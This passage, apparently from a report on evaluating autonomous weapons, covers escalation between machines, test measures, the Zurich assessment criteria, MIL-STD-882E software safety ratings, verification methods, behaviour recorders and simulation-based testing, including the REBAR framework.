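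### Escalation between opposing machines

Machines on opposing sides can trigger hostile responses from each other faster than people can intervene. The UN's disarmament research institute warns that malfunctions in military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation between states (UNIDIR, 2023).

One side cannot rule out this kind of escalation by testing only its own machine. Suppose two rival patrol boats each respond to the other's approach by approaching at a fixed multiple of its speed. The home boat's multiple is 0.9, so it always responds a little more slowly than the rival approached. The rival's multiple is 1.3. Each full exchange multiplies the speed by 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17. After ten exchanges, an approach at 2 metres per second has become one at more than 9. If an exchange takes four seconds, this happens in 40 seconds.

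The confrontation grows if the product of the two multiples is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The home side can measure its own multiple, 0.9, but can only guess the rival's, which may change with the next software update. A cap on approach speed is more dependable. If the home boat may not approach faster than 5 metres per second without an officer's order, the rival's response levels off at 6.5 metres per second.

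A commentary in The Jerusalem Post describes decision cycles shrinking to milliseconds. That could happen between computer programs, but boats and aircraft need seconds to manoeuvre. Even that may be too little time for an officer to understand what is happening and call her counterpart on the other side.

### What to measure

Four measures cover most of these failures.

| Measure | What testers record |
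|---|---|
| Misidentification rate by class | Share of friendly, enemy and civilian machines that the weapon puts in the wrong class, with separate figures for each |
| Minimum separation | Smallest distance between any two machines in each trial, including machines that have stopped |
| Stability after loss of communication | Share of trials in which machines keep their distance and stay in their areas after the links fail |
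| Performance in mixed groups | Change in the other three measures when machines from other makers, or with older software, join the group |

The test for misidentification should include friendly aircraft with broken identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders. An air-defence battery might correctly identify every friendly aircraft that replies to its IFF signal and still shoot down most of those that cannot reply.

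The minimum separation between two aircraft matters more than the average, because they can spend nearly the whole flight a kilometre apart and then collide. Suppose two aircraft fly toward each other at 20 metres per second each, need three seconds to react and turn, and may each be wrong about their position by 100 metres. They would close 120 metres in that time, and their position errors could account for another 200, so their reported positions would have to be at least 320 metres apart when they begin to react.

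Mixed groups need their own trials because good results in a uniform group may not carry over. Emergence, a technology company, told Verdict that language-model agents that behaved predictably in isolation became less predictable among agents built on other models. This is the company's account of its own experiment, and the agents were not weapons, but weapons testers could easily check for the same effect.

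Testers also need records from every machine involved, with synchronised clocks. Christen and colleagues tell evaluators to check whether a robot's behaviour recorder could miss emergent behaviour. In the example of the aircraft and the battery, each machine's log would show a correct response to a threat.

### The "Emergent Properties" criterion

The Zurich schema covers interactions between machines under the criterion "Emergent Properties", whose core question is "Can system-to-system interaction yield unexpected or emergent properties?" This criterion matters more when a robot will work with other robots, as ANYmal did in the 2020 trial.

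| What evaluators know | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sufficient tests with other systems, and no emergent properties expected | Green |
| Sufficient tests, and emergent properties "of limited scope, duration, or impact" | Amber |
| Sufficient tests, and severe emergent properties | No matching description |
| No tests with other systems in a simulated operational environment | Red |
| No interaction with other robots expected | Grey |

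The missing description is a serious gap, because severe emergent behaviour is what a buyer most needs to know about. The separate "Predictability" criterion fills part of it. A system rates red there if past experience suggests that emergent behaviour is likely and the behaviour is hard to explain. But engineers can often explain a dangerous interaction once they have seen it, as with much of the drone boat's behaviour under tow, so red does not fit such cases. Amber does not fit either, because it requires that there were no serious consequences.

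An evaluator could fall back on the schema's general definition of red, but would then have to state in the written reason for the rating whether the system was untested or dangerous, and how severe the worst result was.

The grey rating also exempts too many weapons, because it depends only on whether they will meet other robots. A Patriot battery expected to meet only crewed aircraft could be exempt from the criterion, although both aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 had people on board. Evaluators should apply the criterion whenever a weapon may meet another machine, whether a person or software controls that machine.

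## Assessing the software that controls the weapon

Trials show how a weapon behaved in the situations that testers tried. Examining its software can reveal faults that the trials missed, such as a timer that goes wrong only after 11 minutes in the air. This works best when programmers wrote the rules, as they would for the radar-search aircraft's boundary, time limit and recall order. The aircraft's target recognition may instead be a network trained on data. Checking the code reveals much less about such a network, because no line corresponds to a rule such as "ignore delivery vans".

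### From harmful outcomes to software functions

Hazard analysis works backwards from harm. Engineers list the outcomes they want to prevent, work out what could lead to each one, and identify the software functions involved. Part of the analysis for the radar-search aircraft might look like this:

| Harmful outcome | What could go wrong | Software function |
|---|---|---|
| It attacks a vehicle outside the approved area | The software uses an old position | Boundary check |
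| It attacks after the officer's information has gone out of date | Permission to attack never expires | Mission timer |
| It attacks after a recall order | The software discards the order as corrupted | Message handling |
| It falls on a house | The software overestimates the remaining charge | Battery estimate |

Engineers then write a requirement for each function, such as "The aircraft must not attack more than 30 minutes after launch", and decide how strictly to check it.

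The analysis covers only the hazards that somebody thought of. To cover the 2025 accident in which a drone boat capsized its towboat, it would have had to list autonomy switching on during a tow. Evaluators should therefore ask how the engineers compiled the list, and whether they consulted accident records and people who handle similar machines.

### The American standard

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (May 2012) sets out how military programmes should manage hazards from hardware and software. It assesses most hazards by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. It treats software differently because the probability of a software function failing "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers can measure how quickly a motor wears out by testing similar motors, but a programming error causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur, which might be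 on every flight or never.

The standard therefore combines severity with the amount of control the software has. It defines four levels of severity, and any one of the listed results is enough to reach a level:

- **Catastrophic:** death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million
- **Critical:** permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million
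- **Marginal:** an injury that costs at least one working day, reversible moderate environmental damage, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million
- **Negligible:** anything less

The following table shows how severity and control determine the "software criticality index", where 1 is the strictest.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Autonomous:** controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way to detect a problem and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
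| **2. Semi-autonomous:** controls hazardous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **3. Redundant fault tolerant:** issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| **4. Influential:** informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
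| **5. No safety impact** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Categories 2 and 3 also include some software that only displays or produces safety information. The index sets the minimum work, which the standard calls the "level of rigor":

- **Index 1:** analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing.
- **Index 2:** do the same, but without analysing the code.
- **Index 3:** analyse the requirements and architecture, and do in-depth safety testing.
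- **Index 4:** do safety testing only.
- **Index 5:** do no safety-specific work.

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in "autonomous weapon". An autonomous weapon can contain software from all five categories, and a weapon that a person aims can contain category 1 software, for example to control its fuse.

### Rating two functions

The radar-search aircraft's attack function compares a vehicle's score with a set level and starts the dive. A mistake could kill a driver, so the severity is catastrophic. Nobody confirms the attack, so the function belongs in category 1 and gets an index of 1. Adding a run-time monitor, a simple separate program that blocks any attack outside the boundary, would not change the rating, because the monitor could not stop an attack on a van inside the boundary. Even a safeguard good enough to move the function into category 2 would leave the index at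 1, since a mistake could still kill someone.

If an officer had to confirm each attack, the function might move to category 3. Its index would then be 2, and the standard would no longer require code analysis. But category 3 also requires redundant sources of safety information, and an officer who saw only the software's own classification, as the Patriot crew did in 2003, would not have them.

The battery estimate helps the officer decide whether the aircraft has enough charge to launch. A bad estimate could bring the aircraft down on someone, so the severity is again catastrophic. If the aircraft also measures its charge in flight and lands in time by itself, the estimate only influences her decision, which puts it in category 4 with an index of 3. If nothing else would catch a bad estimate, the estimate needs a stricter category.

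### What the standard leaves open

A programme can skip the work set by the index. If work for index 1 is missing, however, the standard requires the programme to record the software's contribution to risk as "high". The programme manager then either pays for the work or asks the appropriate authority to accept the risk. A representative of the users must formally agree before the authority accepts a high risk.

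The required work is also loosely defined. The mandatory sections do not specify how much testing is "in-depth". *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that MIL-STD-882E does little to define specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from a safety standard for road vehicles. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) provides more detailed guidance.

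The severity scale is a poor measure of harm to civilians, because one death and 50 deaths are both rated catastrophic. The standard also defines a "mishap" as an event that causes unintentional harm. This plainly covers a strike on a van that the aircraft mistakes for a radar, but it is less clear whether it covers the death of a pedestrian if the commander foresaw and accepted that death.

### Is there a newer edition?

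The Pentagon amended the standard on 27 September 2023 but does not appear to have replaced it. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explains that the amendment, Change 1, came from a plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features "such as render safe, pre-planned post-launch abort, and scalable yield". These features would let people make the weapon harmless, cancel an attack after launch, or choose a smaller explosion.

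The changes that Hales lists add a definition of civilian harm and include civilian-harm requirements among the examples of requirements a programme should identify. They do not name any of the features described above, so a buyer who wants the radar-search aircraft to obey a recall order during its dive would still have to put that in the specification.

A working group also considered replacing MIL-STD-882E with a commercial standard, but in December 2022 it rejected the only candidate it thought viable. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that the group had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024. They said that the Air Force would prepare a new edition, 882F, if the responsible bodies approved a revision. A safety supplement that the U.S. Air Force issued in May 2026 still uses 882E with Change 1.

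The closest NATO counterpart to the American standard MIL-STD-882E is AOP-52, *Guidance on Software Safety Design and Assessment of Munition-Related Computing Systems* (2016). AOP-52 covers only software for munitions, whereas MIL-STD-882E covers hazards of every kind and refers readers to AOP-52 for advice on analysing software. AOP-52 also has sections on design features such as safe states, memory checks and watchdog timers, which detect a program that has stopped responding.

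### What each kind of evidence shows

Suppose a programmer mistakenly stores the mission timer's count of hundredths of a second in a 16-bit number, which cannot go above 65,535. The count returns to zero after about 11 minutes. It never reaches 180,000, the count for 30 minutes, so permission to attack never expires. Ten-minute test flights would not reveal this. Even on a longer flight, the error might go unnoticed unless the aircraft found a target after its permission should have ended.

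**Requirements tracing** links each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. It works well for finding omissions, such as a recall requirement that no code implements. It would not expose the timer mistake by itself, because the time limit has code and the link shows only that someone intended that code to meet the requirement.

**Review** means that other engineers read the requirements, design and code. They can spot problems that nobody told them to look for, but they also miss some, so finding no faults might mean that the code is good or that the review was rushed. One way to measure a review is to plant known mistakes. If reviewers find 8 of 10 planted mistakes and 12 real ones, they have probably found about 80 per cent of the real mistakes, leaving about three. This assumes that the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the real ones.

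**Static analysis** uses a program to examine code without running it. A good tool would probably flag the timer, because the code compares a number with a value that the number can never reach. These tools don't tire, but they look for general kinds of mistake and have no information about the mission. They also raise false warnings. If only 20 of 500 warnings are real, tired engineers may dismiss some of those 20.

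**Test coverage** measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose the aircraft may attack only if four conditions hold: the score is high enough, the aircraft is inside the boundary, the time limit has not passed, and no recall order has arrived. Branch coverage requires the tests to produce both results, "attack" and "do not attack". Two tests can do that without the time limit expiring. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, requires testers to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Here that takes at least five tests, one in which all four conditions hold and one for each condition failing alone. Attempting these tests would expose the timer mistake, because testers could not make the time limit expire.

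However, coverage measures only the code that exists. If the programmer had forgotten the recall check, the code would contain three conditions, and four tests could cover it fully even though the aircraft would ignore every recall order.

**Formal proof** uses mathematics to show that a program has a stated property for every possible input, which testing cannot do for any but the smallest programs. An attempt to prove "no attack after 30 minutes" would fail, and the failure could help engineers find the mistake. But a proof depends on its assumptions. If it assumes an accurate clock and the real clock runs 10 per cent slow, an aircraft with a valid proof could still attack more than 33 minutes after launch. Engineers also cannot prove that the aircraft will never attack a civilian vehicle unless they define "civilian vehicle" exactly in terms of what its sensors measure.

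**Fault injection** means causing faults on purpose, for example by freezing the position estimate, corrupting memory or delaying a message. It tests whether the aircraft reaches a safe state when a part fails. It would reveal the timer mistake only by luck, because that mistake occurs while every part of the aircraft is working. There are also too many combinations of faults to test them all, just as there are too many combinations of machines.

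These methods miss different faults, so evaluators should check that the evidence for a function comes from several of them. Repeating one method, such as static analysis, is a poor substitute for adding another, such as a good review.

### When the specification is wrong

Like the test photographs that showed only raised antennas, the specification itself can be wrong. Suppose the programmer corrects the timer so that the aircraft stops attacking exactly 30 minutes after launch. The officer checked the fields at noon and expects the farmers back at one o'clock. Strong wind delays the launch until 12.40, so the aircraft may attack until 1.10, ten minutes after the farmers return.

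The software would pass every test based on the requirement, and a formal proof would verify it against the wrong rule. The specification should have tied the limit to the time of the officer's last check. A reviewer might notice the error by asking why the timer starts at launch, or a realistic exercise with delays might reveal it. The drone boat's 80-metre rule may have been a similar mistake.

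### Recording what happened

A behaviour recorder stores what a machine sensed, decided and did. For the radar-search aircraft, it would need to keep at least:

- the software version, target profile, boundary and time limit
- the sensor data behind each decision, and the resulting score
- the estimated position and its likely error
- every order received, with the sender and time
- changes of mode, faults, and commands to the motors and warhead

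A good test is to replay the record through the same software and see whether it makes the same decision. If it doesn't, the record is probably missing something that affected the decision.

Images take up most of the storage space. A camera that produces 25 one-megabyte images a second would fill 45 gigabytes in a 30-minute flight. Designers could instead keep one image a second for the whole flight, which takes 1.8 gigabytes, plus every image from the ten seconds before and after each attack decision. Investigators would have good evidence about the attacks but much less about radars that the aircraft flew past.

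The recorder also has to survive. An aircraft that destroys itself in the attack may destroy the record too, and jamming may prevent it from sending a copy first. The enemy could recover a surviving recorder, so the data needs to be encrypted.

### Before a mission and after an update

Before each mission, the crew can check that the aircraft carries the approved software by comparing its checksum, a number calculated from the software files, with the checksum of the approved version. If the numbers match, the copy is almost certainly the same, including any mistakes in the approved version. The crew can also read back the stored boundary, send a test recall order, and run the timer at high speed to see whether permission expires. These checks catch damage and wrong settings, but they cannot show that the aircraft will recognise a radar under a net.

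An update can break functions that seem unrelated to it. To correct the timer, the programmer might store the count in a 32-bit number, which takes up two more bytes. If the recorder still expects the old size, it could misread everything that follows and store false positions. Evaluators should therefore ask for four kinds of retesting:

1. tests of the changed function, including the case that caused the original fault
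2. tests of every function that shares data, memory or processor time with it
3. all the tests of safety-critical functions, even those that appear unaffected
4. a trial of the complete aircraft

Tracing makes the second group easier to identify, although engineers can miss connections that nobody recorded.

Changes to data also need retesting. MIL-STD-882E counts data as part of software. Lowering the score needed for an attack from 0.9 to 0.8 changes no instructions, but it could greatly increase false alarms. The standard also requires programmes to keep looking for hazards after a system enters service, and to obtain formal acceptance again if a risk turns out to be higher than they thought.

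### The Zurich criteria for testing, records and responsibility

Christen and colleagues cover these matters mainly through three behavioural criteria.

| Criterion and core question | Green | Amber | Red | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavior recorder:** Can people use stored data to reconstruct an incident and help identify who was responsible, and is it settled who may see the data? | It stores the relevant data securely, and the data plan covers all relevant cases | It may not store the right data, or there are privacy or security risks | There is no recorder, or it is poorly secured | Operating constraints rule out a recorder |
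| **General safety feature testing:** Did a test on delivery check that critical safety features work, and can users retest the software before missions? | Someone has done the first test, and there are built-in tests for every critical safety feature | Tests exist but miss some critical features | The supplier provides no test routines | There are no critical safety features |
| **Responsibility Attribution:** Can users or authorities establish afterwards who was responsible and liable? | Operators have clear roles and training, and tests with real operators show that people can assign responsibility | The design reduces gaps in liability, but there is no training plan, or the buyer intends a use that may make the training insufficient | Poor design, testing or training leaves gaps | There are not several operators and users |

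The grey ratings are the main weakness, because a weapon can receive one despite a serious gap. A weapon that destroys itself on impact might have no room for a recorder that would survive, so it could rate grey even though investigators would have little other evidence of why it attacked. A weapon with no critical safety features would also rate grey for safety testing, even though their absence should worry a buyer more than an incomplete test would. Evaluators should treat a missing recorder or safety feature as a concern in its own right.

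As worded, the green rating for safety testing requires only that someone carried out the first test, not that the weapon passed it. The core question is whether the features work, so a sensible evaluator would require a pass. The criterion also covers tests on delivery and before missions but does not mention tests after updates, so a buyer would need to add those to the contract.

Assigning responsibility depends on the recorder, but a complete log is not enough. Christen and colleagues give the example of two people controlling a system designed for one operator at a time. The log might contain every command but not which of them was supposed to be in charge.

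The criterion's colour descriptions focus on operators, even though its weighting instructions also mention designers, programmers and owners. If one officer operates the radar-search aircraft alone, an assessor could rate the criterion grey. But if the timer mistake led to a wrongful attack, investigators would also need to know who wrote the code, who reviewed it, and who accepted the risk of skipping a test.

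## Testing behaviour in simulation

A simulation runs a weapon's software in an artificial world, where a wrong attack harms nobody. Testers can put a pedestrian beside a radar, break one of the weapon's sensors and add fog within the same minute, then run the scene thousands of times.

Simulation can cover cases that are too dangerous to stage with a live weapon or too rare to wait for. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of test driving to show that such cars have a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. Simulation can also reveal failures that could destroy a real drone. In tests that *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) describes, simulated drones tried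 to fly through foliage that they had temporarily failed to detect, and got trapped or never reached the landing zone.

Testers can also change one thing at a time. If the simulated radar-search aircraft attacks the delivery van with the wet roof rack, they can run the same flight again with a dry rack. If the aircraft then flies past, the glare probably caused the attack. Nobody could repeat a live flight so exactly. Some simulators give different results from identical settings, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note, so testers should first run the unchanged case several times to see how much the results vary.

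Christen and colleagues name simulation as a way to assess at least five of their 37 criteria, including how a system handles dilemmas and how it responds to operators' mistakes. To test the response to mistakes, they envision test users making errors on purpose, so people would act out part of the simulation.

### The steps of a simulated mission

One of the evaluator's questions was what happens if someone walks up to a radar after the aircraft has begun its attack. A simulated test of this goes through six steps:

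1. Testers write a scenario. Ten seconds before impact, a man steps out of a barn 40 metres from a radar and walks toward it.
2. An environment model works out what happens in the artificial world. It moves the man and the vehicles, lights the scene and blows the aircraft sideways.
3. A sensor model turns that world into the signals that the aircraft's camera and receivers would produce, including blur, glare and noise.
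4. The system under test, which here is the aircraft's own software, reads these signals and sends out commands as it would in flight.
5. The simulator logs what happened and what the software detected.
6. A scoring program compares the log with the criterion, for example by checking whether the aircraft broke off before the man came within 30 metres of the radar.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times a second, as the aircraft's own loop does in flight. Playing recorded video to the software is a weaker test, because a recording cannot show the delivery van from a new angle when the aircraft turns for a second look.

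A simulation log is more useful than one from a live flight because the simulator stores the exact position of everyone in the scene. Testers can therefore tell whether the aircraft failed to detect a person or detected them and attacked anyway. A failure to detect someone may call for a better camera, while an attack on a person the aircraft had detected calls for a different rule about when to attack.

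A mistake at any step can invalidate the result. If the sensor model leaves out glare, the test won't show whether glare from the wet roof rack causes the aircraft to misidentify it. A scoring program that counts only strikes on civilian vehicles will pass an aircraft even if it kills the man.

### From models to real hardware

Engineers can replace parts of the simulation with real software and equipment. Lambertenghi and colleagues define four common levels of such testing for cars, and these levels also suit aircraft.

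| Level | What is real | What it could reveal about the radar-search aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing; a model stands in for the control software | A search pattern that leaves gaps between strips |
| Software in the loop | The control software | The mission timer that returns to zero after 11 minutes, if the run is long enough |
| Hardware in the loop | Physical parts, such as the onboard computer | A processor that falls behind and acts late on a recall order |
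| Vehicle in the loop | The whole aircraft, flying in partly or fully simulated surroundings | A gust that carries it over the boundary as it dives at a simulated radar |

The purely digital levels can run on many computers at once, often faster than real time. Real hardware can't be sped up, so a test that includes it takes as long as the mission it represents.

The label "hardware-in-the-loop" doesn't fully describe a test. Two tests with this label could use the same onboard computer, but one might feed it real camera recordings and the other computer-generated images. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore describe each test by six components: the scenario, the other people and vehicles, sensing, position-finding, movement and the control computer. A buyer could ask the manufacturer which of the six were real.

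Fidelity is how accurately a simulation reproduces chosen features of the world, and how much a test needs depends on its purpose. Engineers from several companies said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) that a simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing how it detects its surroundings. Similarly, a landscape of plain green blocks would be enough to test whether the radar-search aircraft turns back at its boundary, provided the wind is simulated accurately, but not whether the aircraft recognises a radar under a net. Even a visually realistic landscape can be useless if the aircraft has a heat camera and every simulated engine is cold.

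A weapon that passes its tests alone can still behave badly when it operates with other machines. Kott and colleagues, writing about software agents that defend computer networks, called for testing a single device, then a networked group, and then the group in a realistic copy of its wider environment. A swarm of search aircraft would need the same sequence of tests.

### Choosing the cases

No simulator can run every possible mission, so testers have to choose. The choice determines what they can conclude from the results.

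A **grid** tries every combination of a few chosen values, such as the 432 combinations of terrain, light, weather and other conditions described earlier. The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes designed experiments that need far fewer runs, including "space-filling" designs, which spread the runs across the whole range of conditions. In one such design, the Latin hypercube, testers who can do 100 runs divide the range of each factor into 100 slices and use each slice once, so they get results for 100 different wind speeds, 100 sun angles and 100 levels of visibility.

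These designs are good for finding where performance drops, such as the visibility below which the aircraft starts to miss radars. But the share of runs that fail is not the failure rate in use, because the designs give thick haze as many runs as clear air, regardless of how often each occurs.

**Random draws from expected use** avoid this problem. Testers use weather records, traffic counts and mission plans to estimate how often each condition will occur, and the computer draws missions in those proportions. Testers then use the share of failed runs to estimate the failure rate. However, most runs will be easy, and the proportions are only a forecast. For example, an opponent who learns that the aircraft struggles with decoys will use more of them.

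Testers can concentrate on difficult conditions and still estimate the failure rate in use if they weight the results by how often each condition occurs on real missions. If haze occurs in 2 per cent of missions but in half of the simulated runs, an aircraft might fail in 3 per cent of the hazy runs and 0.01 per cent of the clear ones. The average across all runs is about 1.5 per cent, but the expected failure rate in use is 0.02 × 3% + 0.98 × 0.01%, or about 0.07 per cent.

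In **automated search**, a program looks directly for failures. It runs a case, measures how close the case came to disaster, and changes the settings to make the next one worse. For the radar search, it might keep adjusting when the man leaves the barn until the aircraft hits him. Testers can also start from a real event. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) describes Surrealist, a tool that copies real drone flights into a simulator and then generates harder versions of them.

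In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers used a search to find two cases in which a simulated self-driving car behaved unsafely, then staged both on a track. The real car was unsafe in five of eight runs. In one, it braked for a hesitating pedestrian, then repeatedly inched forward until it hit the pedestrian. None of the cases that the simulator had rated clearly safe was unsafe on the track, but one that it had rated marginally safe was.

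Five failures in eight cases is a good result for a search, but it does not mean that the car fails 62.5 per cent of the time, because the researchers chose those cases for being dangerous. A search that finds no failures does not establish a low failure rate either, since the researchers may have tested the wrong cases.

| Method | Main use | Does it support a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Grid or designed experiment | Finding which conditions reduce performance | Only if testers weight the results by how often each condition will occur |
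| Random draws from expected use | Estimating how often the weapon will fail | Yes, if the forecast of use is right |
| Automated search | Finding faults to fix | No |

A sensible programme would probably use search first, while engineers can still change the design, and save the random draws for the finished version.

### How many runs are enough?

With random draws, testers can calculate how many runs they need. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one run goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Once this chance falls to 5 per cent, a perfect record would be surprising if the failure rate were really as high as *p*, so testers can be 95 per cent confident that it is lower. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

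*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

For small failure rates, the required number of runs is close to 3 ÷ *p*, which is why the false-alarm test described earlier needed about 3,000 vehicles. If one run fails, testers need about 4,700 runs to show a rate below 1 in 1,000. They should decide before they start whether their plan allows for one failure.

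Much of simulation's appeal is that it can run this many missions quickly. If each mission lasts 30 minutes, 30,000 missions take 15,000 hours. One aircraft flying ten missions a day would need more than eight years, whereas 100 computers running at normal speed would finish in just over six days.

The runs also have to be independent. If the simulator contains only 12 models of delivery van, 30,000 runs test the aircraft against the same 12 vans. Changing the sun angle helps, but the aircraft still isn't tested against any other model.

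Above all, the result applies only to the simulated world. For example, farmers might cover their lorries with hail nets in 2 per cent of real missions, but the simulator has no hail nets. If the aircraft attacks a lorry in half of those missions, its real failure rate is at least 1 per cent. That is 100 times the rate that 30,000 runs without a failure seemed to rule out, and another million runs in the same simulator would not reveal the error.

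### REBAR: from principles to scores

*REBAR*, the test framework mentioned earlier, turns broad ethical principles into scores from simulated missions. DARPA funded the work, which appeared in May 2026. In its test case, which closely resembles the radar search, a simulated quadcopter scans an area for objects such as a mobile radar and reports what it finds.

The framework starts with five principles that the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, recommended in 2019: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Nobody can measure "responsible" directly, so the team broke the principles down into 43 key attributes, then into 121 values, actions and behaviours, and finally into 135 observables that a computer can read from the simulation log. For example, object detection breaks down into detecting objects that matter to the task, and then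 into detecting a specific vehicle. An item can count toward several items above it.

A language model converts a written scenario into settings for the simulator. Another program varies these settings and can produce tens of thousands of versions of the scenario. The drone's software then flies a simulated drone through each version. Testers can also replace the output of the drone's image recognition with perfect or deliberately degraded information, which helps them separate errors in image recognition from errors in decision-making.

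#### Difficulty

Each simulated mission gets a difficulty rating of up to 100 for each observable. In an example about recognising vehicles, the time of day, rain, fog and altitude are each rated, and the lowest rating is the overall difficulty. With the sun five hours from its highest point, fog at level 2 and rain at level 1, the difficulty is 20, because the light rain rates 20 and the other factors rate higher.

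This rule is cautious when a drone passes, since the drone gets credit for no more than the easiest factor, but it is misleading when the drone fails. A midday flight through the thickest fog on the scale would rate only 10, so a drone that failed there would appear to have failed an easy test. Evaluators should look at the individual factors before concluding that a drone cannot handle simple conditions.

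#### Scores and confidence

For each observable, the drone either passes or fails. For example, one observable requires the drone to detect an object in at least half of the camera frames in which the object is in view. A pass earns a score equal to the difficulty, adjusted slightly for doing better or worse than the threshold. A failure earns no score, rather than a score of zero. Each higher level takes the lowest score among the items passed, and its "confidence" is the share of items passed. The final figures are averages over all the runs.

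These rules have an odd effect, shown below for two runs of the same mission and an attribute that depends on three observables, with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. *REBAR* works through the case in the middle row, and the other rows follow from the same rules.

| What the drone does | Score in each run | Final score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything in both runs | 30 and 30 | 30 | 100% |
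| Fails the easiest observable in one run | 30 and 50 | 40 | 83% |
| Fails the easiest observable in both runs | 50 and 50 | 50 | 67% |

If a drone fails the easiest observable in one run, its score rises from 30 to 40, because the lowest remaining score in that run is 50. A drone that passed only the hardest observable in both runs would score 80, with a confidence of 33 per cent. An official who ranked drones by score alone would choose that drone over one that passed everything.

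The team chose this method to track successes and failures separately, and the falling confidence is a warning. The score and the confidence only make sense together. A buyer could set a minimum confidence, then compare the scores of the drones that reach it.

"Confidence" here means a pass rate, not the 95 per cent confidence in the trial-count formula. Three passes out of three give a confidence of 100 per cent, but by that formula the failure rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. A drone that failed only one observable would also have a high overall confidence, even if that observable was about keeping people safe.

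#### What the drone did

The team generated 215 configurations, which produced 12 levels of difficulty. It lists four directions of approach, two levels of concealment, three densities of civilians and three distances to them, but does not list weather. The listed settings allow only 72 combinations, so something else must have varied between configurations.

The team reported five attributes. The drone did well at classifying civilians, classifying enemies, detecting objects in general and completing its mission. It did badly at the fifth, which was to avoid marking targets near bystanders. Confidence in this attribute was low even in low-difficulty configurations, and the team concluded that the drone should not operate where bystanders are likely to be present.

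The drone could recognise civilians, so poor recognition does not seem to explain the failure. The team's conditions for engaging a target cover detection confidence, views from several angles and consistent labels, but not people nearby, so the software may have lacked a rule about bystanders. A test that measured only recognition and mission success would have missed the failure.

The team demonstrated the method on only one simple search program that they had written themselves. This shows that the method can expose a dangerous weakness, but not yet that the scores would rank competing weapons correctly.

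### Ranking scenarios by expected utility

*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes combining ethical measures into a single number so that computers can explore huge numbers of scenarios without a person judging each one. People would design the measures beforehand and choose among the best options afterwards.

The number is an expected utility, which the computer calculates by multiplying each measure's average value by its weight and adding up the results. In one example, an autonomous weapon faces approaching armoured vehicles, and two measures describe its situation: force protection, which stands for the military advantage of attacking, and proportionality. In scenario 1, protecting the force matters more, and the average values are 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality. Scenario 2 is ethically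 more complex, and the values are 8 for force protection and 10 for proportionality.

Akay and colleagues calculate the weights from how much each measure varies across the simulated runs. They try three ways of doing so.

| Source of the weights | Force protection | Proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How evenly the variation is spread over the scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
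| How each measure's spread compares with the other's | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |
| How far the variation departs from an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |

The ranking changes with the method. Scenario 1 comes first whenever force protection gets more than about 46 per cent of the weight, and two of the methods give it only slightly more than that. Akay and colleagues drew 1,200 random samples in place of simulation results, so the example shows how the calculation works but provides no evidence about any weapon.

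How much a measure varies between scenarios is a poor guide to its moral importance. Akay and colleagues reason that casualties should get less weight if they stay high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish the options. That weighting may help someone choose between options, but a buyer would learn little from it about a weapon that always kills many people. Akay and colleagues do assume that a decision-maker has already built the importance of each measure into its scale, which would reduce the problem if someone could do it well.

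The method that uses an expert's view also relies less on human judgement than it appears to. It gives more weight to whichever measure departs further from what the expert expected. Proportionality gets 93 per cent of the weight because the data differed from the expert's expectations, and it would have got none if the data had matched them exactly.

A single total also lets a good result on one measure offset a bad one on another. Proportionality already takes military advantage into account, so adding force protection counts that advantage twice. An attack that the law forbids as disproportionate could even get a high total. *REBAR*'s separate scores are harder to use, but an official can at least see from them that the drone fails near bystanders.

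### When simulation and reality disagree

Engineers miss failures and gain false confidence when a simulator is easier than the real world, while a harsher one makes them waste time fixing failures that would never happen outside it.

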